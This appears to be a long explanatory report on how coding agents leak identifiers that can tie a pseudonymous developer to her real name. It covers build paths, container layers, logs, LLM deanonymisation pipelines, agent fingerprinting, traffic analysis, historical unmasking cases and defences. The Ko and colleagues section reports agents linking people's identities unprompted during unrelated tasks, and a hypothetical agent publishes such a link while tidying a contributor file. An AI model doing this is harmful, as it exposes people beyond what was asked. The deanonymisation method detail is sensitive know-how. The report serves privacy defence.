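The package may also include files that were never part of the project. Claude Code keeps some of a user's project settings in a local file, which can contain permission rules that name files on the user's machine. Anthropic says Claude Code configures Git to ignore the settings file, but programs that build packages don't necessarily follow all of Git's ignore rules. If one of them includes the settings file, anyone who downloads the package can read those names.

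Compiled programs also contain file paths. Go programs normally contain the full paths of the source files on the machine that built them, unless the developer asks for shorter ones. Rust programs usually contain paths for use in crash reports, and those for downloaded libraries begin in the user's home folder. The home folder is usually named after the login name, which on a Mac defaults to the owner's full name in lower case without spaces. Greywren's program, built on Ines's laptop, could therefore contain "/Users/inestalvik" several hundred times, even though it appears nowhere in the source code.

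Go can also record which commit a program was built from. A commit identifier is a hash, so it reveals nothing about the author by itself. But if Ines builds a tool from a private project and publishes the project a year later, anyone with the old tool can match it exactly to the project.

Building in the cloud removes most of these personal paths. If a provider gives every customer's agent the same folder, such as "/workspace", the path doesn't identify any individual customer. This is one of the few cases where an agent's working environment is more private than the user's own machine.

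### Container layers

A container image consists of layers, each storing the files that one build step added or changed. A later step can hide a file from the running program, but the earlier layer still contains it, and everyone who downloads the image receives every layer. This is one way that private keys end up in public images, and files that contain only names can be exposed in the same way.

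If the agent copies greywren's project folder into an image and then deletes the folder's Git data to save space, the data disappears from the running container but remains in the image's layers. Anyone who unpacks the layers can find the whole history, including Ines's email address and possibly branches she never published. The image's configuration usually also lists the build commands, which can include internal hostnames or a maintainer's address.

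Layers can link two images even when neither contains a name. Each layer has a digest, which is a hash of its contents. The files in a layer normally carry the times at which the build changed them, so two people who run the same commands on different days tend to get different digests. Sharing an official Ubuntu layer doesn't link two images, because millions of others have it too. But if greywren's image and one from Ines's employer share a layer that appears nowhere else, the most likely explanation is that one machine built both and reused a saved layer.

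Build tools reuse image layers whenever they can to save time, so an agent that works on two projects from the same laptop will share layers between them by default. The only sign of this in the build output will be a quick build.

### Logs pasted into public issues

Software maintainers ask for complete logs with bug reports, and an agent can supply them much more readily than most users. Lines of terminal output often begin with the login name and the computer's name, and error messages contain paths in the home folder. A detailed SSH log lists the fingerprints of the keys the client offered and the server's address. A single report from greywren about a failed upload could include Ines's login name, her laptop's name and the fingerprint of her work key.

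Commands used to check for a leak can also cause one. The commands in Aident AI's guide print the configured email addresses to the terminal, and the guide warns readers not to paste the output into an issue or a shared agent transcript. It also advises against asking the agent to explain the output if that would put a private address back into the agent's context.

Transcripts are a growing part of the problem because bug reports about agents often need them. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's local transcripts to also record the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and other details of each request, so that users who share a transcript can give developers an exact copy of what happened. If the account's email address is still in the model's context, as described in the July report, a transcript could contain it even when nobody mentioned it in the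 conversation. Someone who checked only the visible conversation before posting the file would not see the address.

An issue is only slightly easier to correct than a commit. GitHub lets people edit their posts, but other users can read the earlier versions in the edit history unless someone deletes those too. Project members who follow the discussion may also have received the original by email within seconds. If greywren's agent posts a log at night and Ines removes it in the morning, any emailed copies remain.

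## Linking people by writing, behaviour and context when no key matches

Suppose Ines had made none of these mistakes, and greywren had its own key, email address and agent sessions from the start. An observer could still read three years of greywren's commit messages, bug reports and forum posts, which mention a greenhouse that blew down, a talk at a small conference and repeated complaints about one build tool. Investigators have long been able to identify people from such details, but it took hours for each target, so few bothered unless the target was important. Language models can now do most of the reading and searching for a few dollars.

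### Matching accounts in four stages

Lermen and colleagues tested this at scale in work published in February 2026. In one experiment they started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 active users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Their system works in four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads an account's posts and writes a short profile of the person, with details such as jobs, places and interests.
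2. Search: another model converts each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing these lists takes little computation, so the system can quickly pick out the 100 Hacker News profiles closest to a given LinkedIn profile.
3. Reason: a cheap language model chooses the most likely of the 100, or none. A more capable one then examines that pair closely.
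4. Calibrate: the second model rates its confidence in the match, and the system reports only matches above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers recall, the share of true matches that the system finds.

For greywren, the first stage would condense three years of passing remarks into a paragraph about a phone-software developer who grows vegetables. The third stage might connect greywren's complaint about losing a job to Ines Talvik's profile, which shows a change of employer in the same month. A fixed list of attributes would not include a detail like that.

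For comparison, Lermen and colleagues adapted the Netflix attack to 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. The table shows how many of the 987 people each method found:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Language-model profiles and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

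Most of the gain at high precision comes from the reasoning stage. Embeddings are good at finding people with similar lives but poor at identifying the right person among them.

The system also works fairly well with more candidates. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to about 55% with all 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to 27% for 100 million candidates, about the scale of a large code-hosting site. They call their extrapolations coarse, and this one is for a pool more than 1,000 times larger than the full set of 89,000.

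People who write more are easier to match. In another experiment, the researchers split the posts of Reddit users who discussed films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. An agent that writes long bug reports and detailed commit messages on greywren's behalf could therefore make greywren easier to find, even if no single message reveals much.

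Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their system would still find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision even if only one in 10,000 of the people sought were among the candidates, but their test was too small to confirm this. By the precision formula given earlier, the system could wrongly name someone for only about one in a million of the people who were not among the candidates. The test included only about 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no errors on them, its true error rate could be as high as 1 in 1,700, which would put precision below 2%.

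### Letting an agent search the web

The same researchers also gave an AI agent descriptions of people and let it search the open web for their names. They chose 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they could check the answers. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed anything that would make the search trivial. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

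It did less well on two smaller groups of Reddit users, finding 25% to 52% of them at 72% to 90% precision. The researchers also tried it on redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The agent identified 9 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and named two others who didn't fit their transcripts. There was no list of correct answers, so the researchers judged these matches themselves.

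Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous. They argue that this bias inflates recall but shouldn't affect how often the system guesses wrongly. Even if they are right, lower recall would reduce precision. If the agent again named the wrong person 25 times but found only a tenth as many right ones, about 23, its precision would drop from 90% to 48%.

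Another feature of the test made identification harder than it would be in practice. Before the search, the researchers removed social media handles, personal web addresses and GitHub repositories, because these identify their owner directly. Coding agents leave the same kinds of traces, and a real attacker would search for them first. The 67% therefore applies to people whose most revealing traces had already been removed. An attacker who found a single commit with an email address that identified its author would not need the four-stage system.

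The matching experiment used GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which date from late 2025. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 family, and more capable models would probably do better. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, and recall on the film discussions from 1.4% to 2.8%. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of identifying people fell at the same rate, a search that cost $1 to $4 in February would cost roughly 10 to 50 cents by December.

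### Identifying someone without being asked

Ko and colleagues (ICML, a machine-learning conference, 2026) also examined what agents do when nobody asks them to identify anyone. They began with two famous releases of supposedly anonymous data.

In their repeat of the Netflix attack, the agents received plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates, and could write their own code. With two ratings, GPT-5 had a 79.2% success rate, which beat the 2008 method. Claude 4.5 reached only 53.3%, with large differences between runs, because it often left several candidates unresolved. GPT-5 was better at using small differences in dates and ratings to choose between them. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the 2008 method were almost level, at 99.0% and 98.8%. In this test, only GPT-5 was clearly more accurate than the 2008 method, and only when it had very few ratings to work with.

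The other release was a set of search histories that AOL, an internet company, published in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. Ko and colleagues discarded histories in which people had searched for their own names. From the rest they picked 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web access, running on Google's Gemini, identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In one case it combined a specialised profession, local institutions and certain kinds of venue until only one person fitted. Because the researchers had chosen histories with distinctive details, the result doesn't show what share of ordinary users an agent could identify.

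The researchers also tested the agent on ChatGPT conversations, after masking names, email addresses and file paths. The agent identified one person from 30 conversations, and the researchers could check the answer because that person belonged to their own group. They had left out conversations that were mainly about debugging, so the test doesn't cover typical coding-agent sessions.

Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink to study requests that have nothing to do with identity. Each case has two tables of ten records, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. In one case, the user asks whether customers who review products also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 16 of 20 cases when the tables described personal attributes, and in 14 of 20 when they described times and places. The older o4-mini did so in 5 to 10 of 20, and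 GPT-5 in at most 5.

When the user asked for a match without naming anyone, GPT-5 found one in 16 to 18 of 20 cases. It mostly didn't make such matches unless asked. An instruction to protect privacy greatly reduced linkage by all three models.

These tables are tiny, and Ko and colleagues designed the tasks to need both. Finding out whether reviewers spend more is hard without matching at least some reviews to customers, so the task itself may have required some of the linkage. But GPT-5 rarely named anyone and still scored 0.87 out of 1 for completing the harmless tasks, compared with 0.97 for Claude 4.5, so most of the work evidently didn't require identifying people.

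Coding tasks can also lead an agent to link people in this way. Many Git projects keep a file that lists which names and email addresses belong to the same contributor. Suppose greywren and Ines Talvik have both contributed to a project, and its maintainer asks an agent to remove duplicates from that file. The agent might notice that the two use the same rare build tool and make the same spelling mistakes, and merge their entries. It would then have published a link between the two names, when the maintainer only wanted a tidy list.

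### Recognising which agent wrote something

Removing an agent's credit line from a commit doesn't necessarily hide which agent made it. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It used 41 features, including the length of commit messages, the format of descriptions and the density of comments in the code, and told the five agents apart with an F1 score of 97.2%.

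An F1 score combines precision and recall into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Claude Code had 82% precision and 57% recall, so its F1 was 2 × 0.82 × 0.57 / 1.39, or 67%. The overall F1 is much higher because it weights each agent by its number of pull requests. Codex, with an F1 of 99%, accounted for 65% of the pull requests, and Claude Code accounted for 1.4%. The unweighted average of the five agents' scores is about 89%.

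Some of that success could have come from text that the agents add to identify themselves. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), therefore removed credit lines, session links, templates and the tools' names before the analysis.

With text alone, the weighted F1 score fell only from 97.3% to 94.7%, so most agents are recognisable from how they write. Copilot, for example, opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Identifying Claude Code depended far more on its credit line, without which its score dropped from 72% to 45%.

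The follow-up also found that Codex's commit messages are unusually short, correcting the earlier paper's description of them as long and multi-line. The earlier analysis had measured how useful message format was for recognising Codex, which doesn't show whether the messages are long or short.

Telling five known agents apart is easier than spotting an agent's work among everybody else's. In October, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) attempted the harder task in *Agent or Human?*, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. They masked the agents' signatures and tested their detectors on unseen projects. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, meaning it scored a random agent commit higher than a random human one 85.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

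But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, so even the best detector would be wrong about most of the commits it flagged. Out of 1,000 commits, 59 would come from agents. The detector would flag about 88 commits with a precision of 33%: 29 by agents and 59 by people. It mostly detected wordiness. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, the AUC of their main detector for Claude Code fell to 0.543, barely better than guessing.

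GPT-6 Sol, a newer general-purpose model, reached an AUC of 0.802 on a smaller sample when given 16 labelled examples, about the same as the simpler trained detectors. The AUC for detecting Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, apparently because fewer of its commits carried its usual template for a while, and then recovered.

None of this identifies the agent's user. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) divides authorship analysis into five tasks, with finding the human author and finding the language model as two separate tasks. Claude Code made about 5% of the recent commits in Horikawa and colleagues' sample. If 5% of developers use it, knowing that greywren is one of them would provide 4.3 bits of information, as much as the time zone in the earlier example. A guess from a detector that is usually wrong would provide less.

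### Whether an agent hides its user's style

Programmers have their own habits of naming, layout and structure. Ghaleb notes that in research on human authors, code style is the strongest clue to who wrote something. Comparing styles no longer requires training a special classifier. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) describes experiments in which a language model received one to three code samples from each candidate author and had to identify which of them, if any, had written another piece.

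If an agent writes the code, the code might show the agent's habits instead of the user's. None of these studies tests that directly, by having the same programmers work with and without an agent and then trying to match the results, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

In both Ghaleb's follow-up and the October study, code was a much weaker clue than the text describing it. Agents seem to write fairly similar code, so a project written mostly by an agent should contain fewer of its owner's habits. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code written with AI help differs little in structure from comparable human code, although it has more comments. People had selected and edited that code before publishing it. Agents also often follow the conventions of the surrounding files, so if Ines wrote the first version of greywren's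 program herself, an agent may keep imitating her style.

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, could identify who wrote news articles. The system measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, then gives the model these measurements along with the texts. Its F1 score was 0.827 when it had to decide whether a particular journalist had written an article and could consult 500 of that journalist's other articles. When it wasn't given a suspect, its first choice was right only 7.8% of the time, even with a prepared database of journalists.

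Zhang and Zhang then had a language model paraphrase the articles. With a known suspect, the score fell only to 0.762. Without one, the share of articles whose author was among the top three guesses fell from 15.6% to 3.5%. Plain paraphrasing therefore protected authors well against a stranger but little against someone who already suspected them. Rewriting aimed at the author's most recognisable habits lowered the score with a known suspect further, to 0.561, close to chance.

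Agent-written code may preserve less of a developer's style than a paraphrase does, because the agent may start from a one-line request instead of the author's complete text. But many developers write standing instructions for their agents about naming, comments and tone. If Ines keeps hers in a file that applies to every project on her laptop, the agent will follow the same preferences for greywren and for her employer. The two projects could then share a style that neither would have had if she had used an agent without instructions.

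Disguising a person's writing style, even perfectly, would not hide the subject matter. Researchers who study writing style usually try to exclude the topic, because two people who write about gardening may look alike for that reason alone. Lermen and colleagues instead relied mainly on what people had written about. An agent can rewrite every sentence in greywren's bug reports, but the reports will still concern the same phones, build tool and conference.

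### What network traffic reveals

An internet provider, an employer or the operator of a café's wifi can also observe an agent's network traffic. Encryption hides the content of the traffic, but not its timing or volume, and often not the names of the sites. These observers may already know who the user is and can use the traffic to learn what that person is doing, whereas someone who starts with a pseudonym is trying to find the person behind it.

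*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that answer questions by reading many websites. Some people run these agents on their own computers for privacy. One such agent visited an average of about 70 different domains per question, far more than most people would for the same purpose. The researchers gave GPT-4o the list of domains, along with five examples, and asked it to reconstruct the question.

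In the main test, on 20 questions, the reconstructions scored 77% for matching the original's purpose, 73.5% for needing the same kind of source, and only 52% for matching the specific subject. The observer would often learn that someone was comparing medical treatments, but less often which ones. Another language model did the scoring, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Jeong and colleagues also tried to infer personal traits from a simulated week of browsing by 35 invented people. With all seven sessions, they typically inferred 12 to 14 of each person's 32 traits with high accuracy, and at most 19. Health insurance status scored 98%, but guessing the most common answer for everyone would also score well if most of the invented people had insurance. The researchers had also written some of each person's traits into the questions, and real users may reveal theirs less regularly.

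The attack assumes that the user has no VPN (a service that hides which sites a connection leads to) and that site names are visible. Adding decoy questions reduced the leak but didn't stop it. Many of the visits were unnecessary. When the agent used only a tenth of the domains, the quality of its reports hardly changed, while the score for recovering the question's purpose fell from 77% to 61%.

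Other researchers have tried to recognise the agent itself from its traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes AgentPrint, which learns the traffic patterns of different agents and then infers facts about users from the agents they use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives AgentPrint's F1 score for recognising agents as 0.866. Inferring users' traits from their agents is more speculative, because it relies on who tends to use each agent. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends the approach to groups of agents, using 2,838 recorded runs to test whether an observer can tell what task they are working on. It also cites evidence that laboratory results for older traffic attacks may not carry over to real networks.

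Organisations can also use these methods legitimately, to audit what agents do without reading their users' messages, and *ANT* (2026) provides 276,417 recorded network flows for this purpose. Traffic tends to surge as an agent begins each new kind of action, which helps to show what it is doing. But *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that the approach needs a monitoring point on the network and separately trained models for each agent and provider. It also gives only a probability and doesn't show which user or program produced the traffic.

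None of these studies measures how much a coding agent's traffic reveals about a pseudonymous project. A much simpler observation might be enough to link Ines to greywren. If the agent updates greywren's download page while her laptop is on her employer's wifi, the network's logs may record an SSH connection from the laptop to greywren's server. Anyone who can read the logs can look up which website uses the server's address.

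## How linked identifiers have been used to find and target people

A log entry that connects Ines's laptop to greywren's server harms her only if someone finds it, works out whose laptop it is and decides to act. Any of these steps can fail. The match may be coincidental or planted, a correct match may lead only to another pseudonym, and most people who learn a developer's name have no use for it. If, for example, a match is right 85% of the time, a right match leads to a name half the time, and 1 in 20 people who get that far do some harm, the chance of harm is about 2%. But someone who goes looking because they are angry with greywren will almost certainly act on what they find, which raises the chance to more than 40%.

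Most well-documented cases come from police and journalists, who usually have to explain how they identified someone. Stalkers and criminals don't have to, so the public record probably makes linking identifiers look less harmful than it is.

### Two drug markets

Silk Road, an online market mainly for illegal drugs, ran as an onion service from 2011 until the US government shut it down in October 2013. Its operator called himself Dread Pirate Roberts. An appeals court opinion, *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017), sets out the evidence that he was Ross Ulbricht, who lived in San Francisco.

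The username altoid was an early link between Silk Road and Ulbricht. At the start of 2011, someone used it to advertise the new site on two forums. About nine months later, altoid posted a job advert with a Gmail address containing Ulbricht's full name, according to a news report quoted by Schneier in *Silk Road Author Arrested Due to Bad Operational Security*.

Another name, "frosty", connected Ulbricht to the server. In March 2012 someone using an account in his name asked on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, how to connect to an onion service from a PHP program. Less than a minute later the account's username changed to frosty, and some weeks later its email address changed to frosty@frosty.com. *It Was DPR, in the Tor HS, With the BTC* (the grugq, 2013), which summarises the criminal complaint, reports that the FBI found an administrator's SSH key labelled frosty@frosty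 on the Silk Road server.

According to CIO's *Prosecutors tighten case against alleged Silk Road mastermind*, the match was in the key's comment, which normally starts with the user's login name, and Ulbricht's laptop had a single account called Frosty. Many people use that nickname and anyone can type it into a comment, but the match became good evidence because the Stack Overflow account had started under Ulbricht's real name and had been used to ask about running code against an onion service. The server also held a script with code from that discussion, although any reader could have copied it.

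Public records alone were not enough to link the server to its owner. Visitors to Stack Overflow saw only "frosty", and The Register (2013) reported that the FBI used a subpoena to get the original account name. The FBI also needed a copy of the server before it could read the key. An FBI agent said the server had become reachable without Tor. Joshua Horowitz, one of Ulbricht's lawyers, studied the server's configuration files and disputed this in *Declaration of Joshua J. Horowitz* (2014). According to emptywheel's *A Remarkable Date for the Virgin Birth of the Silk Road Investigation* (2014), the government replied that hacking the server would have been legal anyway. The frosty key therefore helps explain how the FBI linked the server to its owner, but not how it found the server.

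At trial, prosecutors had a much stronger match. Dread Pirate Roberts had signed his posts with a PGP key whose public half never changed, and agents found the private half on Ulbricht's laptop. This match alone did not rule out the defence's argument that Ulbricht had handed the site over early on and returned just before his arrest, because a private key can be passed on with a website. But the laptop also held thousands of pages of chat logs, a journal about running the site, and about $18 million in bitcoins, 89% of which came from Silk Road's servers.

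Investigators had also suspected two other men of being Dread Pirate Roberts before dropping the theory. Carl Force, an agent on the case, secretly opened an account on Silk Road, told Dread Pirate Roberts that he knew his real name, and demanded $250,000 to keep it quiet. The name belonged to one of the two wrong suspects, so Dread Pirate Roberts dismissed the threat as bogus. If Force had published the name, he would have publicly accused the wrong man of running the world's best-known drug market. Force later pleaded guilty to extortion, among other crimes.

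The operator of AlphaBay, a later market, revealed his identity through an email address. VICE's *Alleged Dark Web Kingpin Doxed Himself With His Personal Hotmail Address* quotes the government's complaint, which says that his personal address was in the headers of password-recovery messages and of the welcome message that new forum members received in December 2014. Most mail programs hide the full header, so the mistake is about as easy to miss as a wrong address in a Git commit. Investigators learned of the address only in December 2016, but it could still identify him.

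SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that the address belonged to Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian. According to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*, Cazes had also used AlphaBay's identifiers, including a nickname and a company name, elsewhere online. DEA's *AlphaBay, The Largest Online 'dark Market,' Shut Down* (2017) says prosecutors then moved to seize assets belonging to Cazes and his wife in several countries. He died before trial, so no jury tested this account.

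### Websites and servers with a common operator

Google Analytics, a tool that counts a website's visitors, used to put an account code in the source of each page, so sites managed from the same account shared a code. The journalist Lawrence Alexander used this to investigate an anonymous gallery of pro-Kremlin memes for Global Voices (2015). He found its code on seven other sites. One of those had also used a second code, which led him to nineteen more sites and then to three more Analytics accounts.

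Sites with the same code can have different registrants. A web agency might manage several clients' sites from one account, and someone who copies another site's page may copy the code with it. *Digital Forensics*, a handbook chapter on the technique, therefore slightly overstates the link when it concludes that such sites have the same registrant, whether a person, an organisation or a media group. Alexander said that the codes showed common management but did not identify who was behind the sites.

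The name came from a different identifier, an email address that domain registration records listed for most of the sites. Less than a minute of searching turned up that address next to a man's name on a Russian social network. His date of birth matched an entry in a leaked staff list from the Internet Research Agency, a pro-Kremlin propaganda operation in St Petersburg. When Global Voices contacted him, he neither confirmed nor denied that he was involved.

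Linking the sites helped readers, because some of them posed as independent Ukrainian sources. But the evidence pointed to one apparent employee and didn't show who had ordered the work. The method has also become less useful since Google replaced these codes in 2023, because the new ones reveal much less about which sites belong together.

Security teams group attackers' servers in a similar way, by looking up host keys in the Passive SSH database. They can then block the matching servers without learning who owns them. Dulaunoy and colleagues were also building a module to automatically add the database's records to reports on MISP, a platform where security teams share details of attacks. They describe what the database can do but don't report a particular attack it exposed. The Catch-22 study gives firmer evidence, although it searched for the keys intruders use to log in, not host keys.

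Blocking servers by host key can also block a bystander's server that has the same key. This might happen with the ready-made host keys that APNIC's *Journeys in hosting 1 x precomputed SSH host keys* (2025) describes. Someone who has a copy of a server's host keys could also put them on their own machine and lead investigators to the wrong operator.

### Attacks on developers

Criminals have reason to target software maintainers, because one maintainer's account can deliver malware to everyone who uses a package. In July 2025, PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, warned of fake emails asking users to verify their addresses (PyPI, 2025). The emails probably went to people who had published their address in a package's metadata. The link went to pypj.org, with a "j" in place of the "i".

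PyPI's *Incident Report* (2025) explains that the fake site passed traffic to and from the real one, so the attackers could capture a password and possibly a one-time login code. A hardware security key would have stopped them, because it works only with the real site. The fake site deceived four users. The attackers used one of their accounts to publish two malicious releases of the num2words package, and the package's owner removed them within hours. SecurityWeek later reported another wave of emails that used a different fake domain.

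PyPI believes that the attackers took the addresses from package metadata but says it "cannot know for certain". On the Python forum, in a thread called *PyPI.org Phishing attack*, a recipient who described themselves as "a nobody" wondered whether the attackers had chosen people whose projects PyPI had once marked as critical. The attackers didn't need to link any identifiers, since each address was already listed with the package it could help them access. If greywren's package had listed Ines's personal address, they would have emailed her there without knowing that she used two names.

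GitHub's *Security alert* (2023) describes an earlier campaign that comes closer to linkage. Attackers targeted the personal accounts of employees of technology firms, many of them in cryptocurrency or online gambling and a few in cybersecurity, and invited them to join projects that relied on malicious npm packages. An attacker who chooses a personal account because of its owner's job has to know where the owner works. Many people list their employer on their profile. A work email address in a commit could reveal the employer of those who don't, but the alert gives no evidence that these attackers looked there.

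The axios attack of 2026 took far more effort. Axios is a JavaScript library with almost 100 million downloads a week, according to The Hacker News' *UNC1069 Social Engineering of Axios* (2026). Its maintainer, Jason Saayman, said the attackers had tailored their approach to him, in an account that Willison (2026) quotes. They posed as the founder of a company and invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with the company's branding. They set up a video meeting, where he saw an error message with instructions to install an update, according to SecurityWeek. The update was malware that gave them control of his computer, and they used it to publish malicious versions of axios.

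Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* says that the attackers spent weeks targeting this maintainer. The group, which researchers link to North Korea, also approached other prominent maintainers, without success. Those maintainers' packages have billions of downloads combined. They work under their own names, and their packages' popularity is public, so an attacker could have picked them from a ranking.

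These attacks show that criminals research individual developers and can do a lot of damage with public information, but not that anyone matched keys, session links or stray email addresses across identities. None of them involved a pseudonymous developer who was harassed after such a match revealed their name. That risk is a reasonable inference, because investigators have unmasked pseudonymous people through reused identifiers and, separately, attackers have spent weeks targeting a single maintainer. There is no basis for estimating how often it happens. Victims have good reasons not to publicise the link that exposed them, and as PyPI found, even the organisation that investigates an attack may not learn how the attackers chose their targets.

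### Who has the most to lose

The danger depends less on the type of identifier than on who would want the answer:

| Who | What a link could reveal | Who might use it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer who uses their own name | Little that isn't already public | Criminals who want to tamper with a package | Attacks are well documented and needed no linkage |
| Pseudonymous maintainer | Legal name, employer, home | People angry about the project | Police and journalists have unmasked site operators; harassment by this route is plausible |
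| Activist | Which people and servers belong to a campaign | A hostile government | Plausible |
| Security researcher | Employer, undercover accounts, test servers | The criminals they study | Attackers have targeted people in the field; the role of linkage is unknown |
| Firm | Servers it never advertised, names of clients | Intruders and competitors | Researchers have demonstrated the method, but no known victim |

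In *Public SSH keys can leak your private infrastructure*, Golubin calls the leak no big deal for most people but a possible problem for companies with critical or industrial infrastructure. He also passes on a reader's warning that a company's private GitLab server may publish its users' keys. Outsiders can't list the users, but they can find out who works there by guessing common usernames. A company that discovers an exposed server can move it to another address. Exposure is harder for Ines to undo because she can't easily move her family or change her name.

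Opponents also differ in how much proof they need. Prosecutors had to convince a jury that Ulbricht was Dread Pirate Roberts, and his lawyers could challenge each link. A stalker or a secret police force can act on a guess. A weak match that no court would accept may therefore endanger an activist, or a stranger wrongly identified as the activist.

Keeping identities apart can attract suspicion too. The Silk Road complaint said that criminals often use pseudonyms and fictitious email addresses to hide who they are. Techdirt's *FBI's Case Against Silk Road Boss Is A Fascinating Read* objected that people who have lawful reasons to stay anonymous, or just want less spam, do the same. Ines changed her author name for a good reason, but an observer who sees only the change might read it as a sign of guilt.

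### What investigators and defenders would lose

Most developers work under their own names and benefit from being easy to link. An employer can see years of their work, and a maintainer can check whether a new contributor has a history elsewhere. Such a check might help against attacks like the one on axios, since years of connected activity may be harder to fake than a logo and a Slack workspace.

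If everyone left fewer traces, police would probably cope better than journalists or security teams. In the Silk Road case, police had a subpoena, a search warrant for the laptop, and five court orders to monitor internet traffic to and from Ulbricht's home router and other devices. Alexander had no such powers and worked from website code, registration records and a leaked document. A security team looking for the rest of an attacker's servers may have only a key to work from.

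Legal powers don't fully replace public traces, because police must first know whose router to monitor. By October 2013, an undercover investigator had taken over a Silk Road administrator's account and could get Dread Pirate Roberts to log in on cue, but police had to know he was Ulbricht to know which library to watch. Ulbricht and Cazes both made careless mistakes, and a coding agent that reliably kept identities apart would make such mistakes rarer for criminals as well as for Ines.

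## Ways to keep identities separate, and what they cost

If greywren had had its own SSH key, the server would have refused the key from Ines's work account. The email address in the commit, the family site in the certificate and the session link would still have leaked. Each defence prevents one kind of link, so a developer with two identities needs several and has to know which links each one leaves.

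### Keys and servers

The simplest defence against key matching is to use a new key pair for each purpose. An agent can make one in a second, but by default the laptop still offers all of its keys to any server it connects to.

In *Agent Identity for Git Commits*, Poehnelt avoids this by naming one key file and turning on IdentitiesOnly, an SSH option that makes the client ignore any other keys in ssh-agent. Even with this option on, the client offers the keys stored under standard names if no key file is named. If the user's settings name one key for all servers and another for greywren's, SSH may offer both to a server that rejects the first.

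Short-lived SSH certificates separate identities further because the user's own key no longer has to be on the server. Ines would keep an extra key pair as a signing authority and put its public half on the server, which would then accept any key with a valid certificate from that authority. Whenever the agent needed access, she would sign a new key for it, with a list of permitted usernames and an expiry time perhaps an hour away. Until the certificate expired, an outsider who obtained it could test whether the server accepts it, because the first query of a login needs no private key.

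The authority's key can then link the identities, because every certificate contains it. Each certificate also contains a label that often holds the user's name. If Ines used one authority for work and for greywren, the operator of a server that received both certificates could see that they had the same signer. Servers can also have SSH certificates, which they send to anyone who connects, so signing both servers' keys with one authority would link the servers publicly.

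If Ines closes the SSH port to the public internet, outsiders can't test any keys against it. Only machines on a private network, such as a VPN she runs herself, can reach the port, while the download page stays public. Scanners can't collect the host key either, though databases such as Passive SSH keep what they already recorded. Ines has to close the port on both the IPv4 and the IPv6 address, and she needs another way in if the private network fails. Companies that run private networks as a service usually ask users to sign in, and if she adds all her machines under one login, the company has a list of them.

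The link in greywren's web certificate is easier to remove. The agent can request a separate certificate for each site, each with its own key. The public logs will show that the two certificates were issued within seconds of each other, but certificate authorities issue thousands every minute, so the timing is weak evidence of a link. For test sites, the agent can use a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain and keeps the individual names out of the logs.

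### Email addresses in Git

GitHub's *Setting your commit email address* explains how to give a single project its own address, the step that Ines forgot. Of the safeguards for people who forget, two would not have helped her:

| Safeguard | Would it have kept her address out of the release? |
|---|---|
| Git's refusal to guess an identity | No, because the laptop had a default address and Git didn't need to guess |
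| GitHub's block on pushes that expose an email address | No, because the address isn't on greywren's account |
| A check before each commit that allows only greywren's address | Yes, if the check runs |

According to Git's documentation, the first of these, user.useConfigOnly, is off by default. It works best on a machine with no default address, where Git will block the first commit in each new copy of a project until an address is set. A person who sees the error message will probably think about which identity to use, but an agent may just copy an address from the nearest project that has one.

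Many developers use a no-reply address from GitHub. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Public email configuration* tells staff how to set one up so that their government addresses stay out of public commits. A no-reply address hides the mailbox but still identifies the account, because it normally consists of the account's ID number and username, according to GitHub's *Email addresses reference*. Talvik's no-reply address in greywren's project would reveal nearly as much as her real one.

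The ID number also stays the same when the username changes. This lets people keep credit for their old commits, but a developer who renames a personal account to a pseudonym keeps the old number too. Some accounts created before 18 July 2017 have no-reply addresses without the number. Their commits lose the connection to the account after a rename, so the older format is more private in this case.

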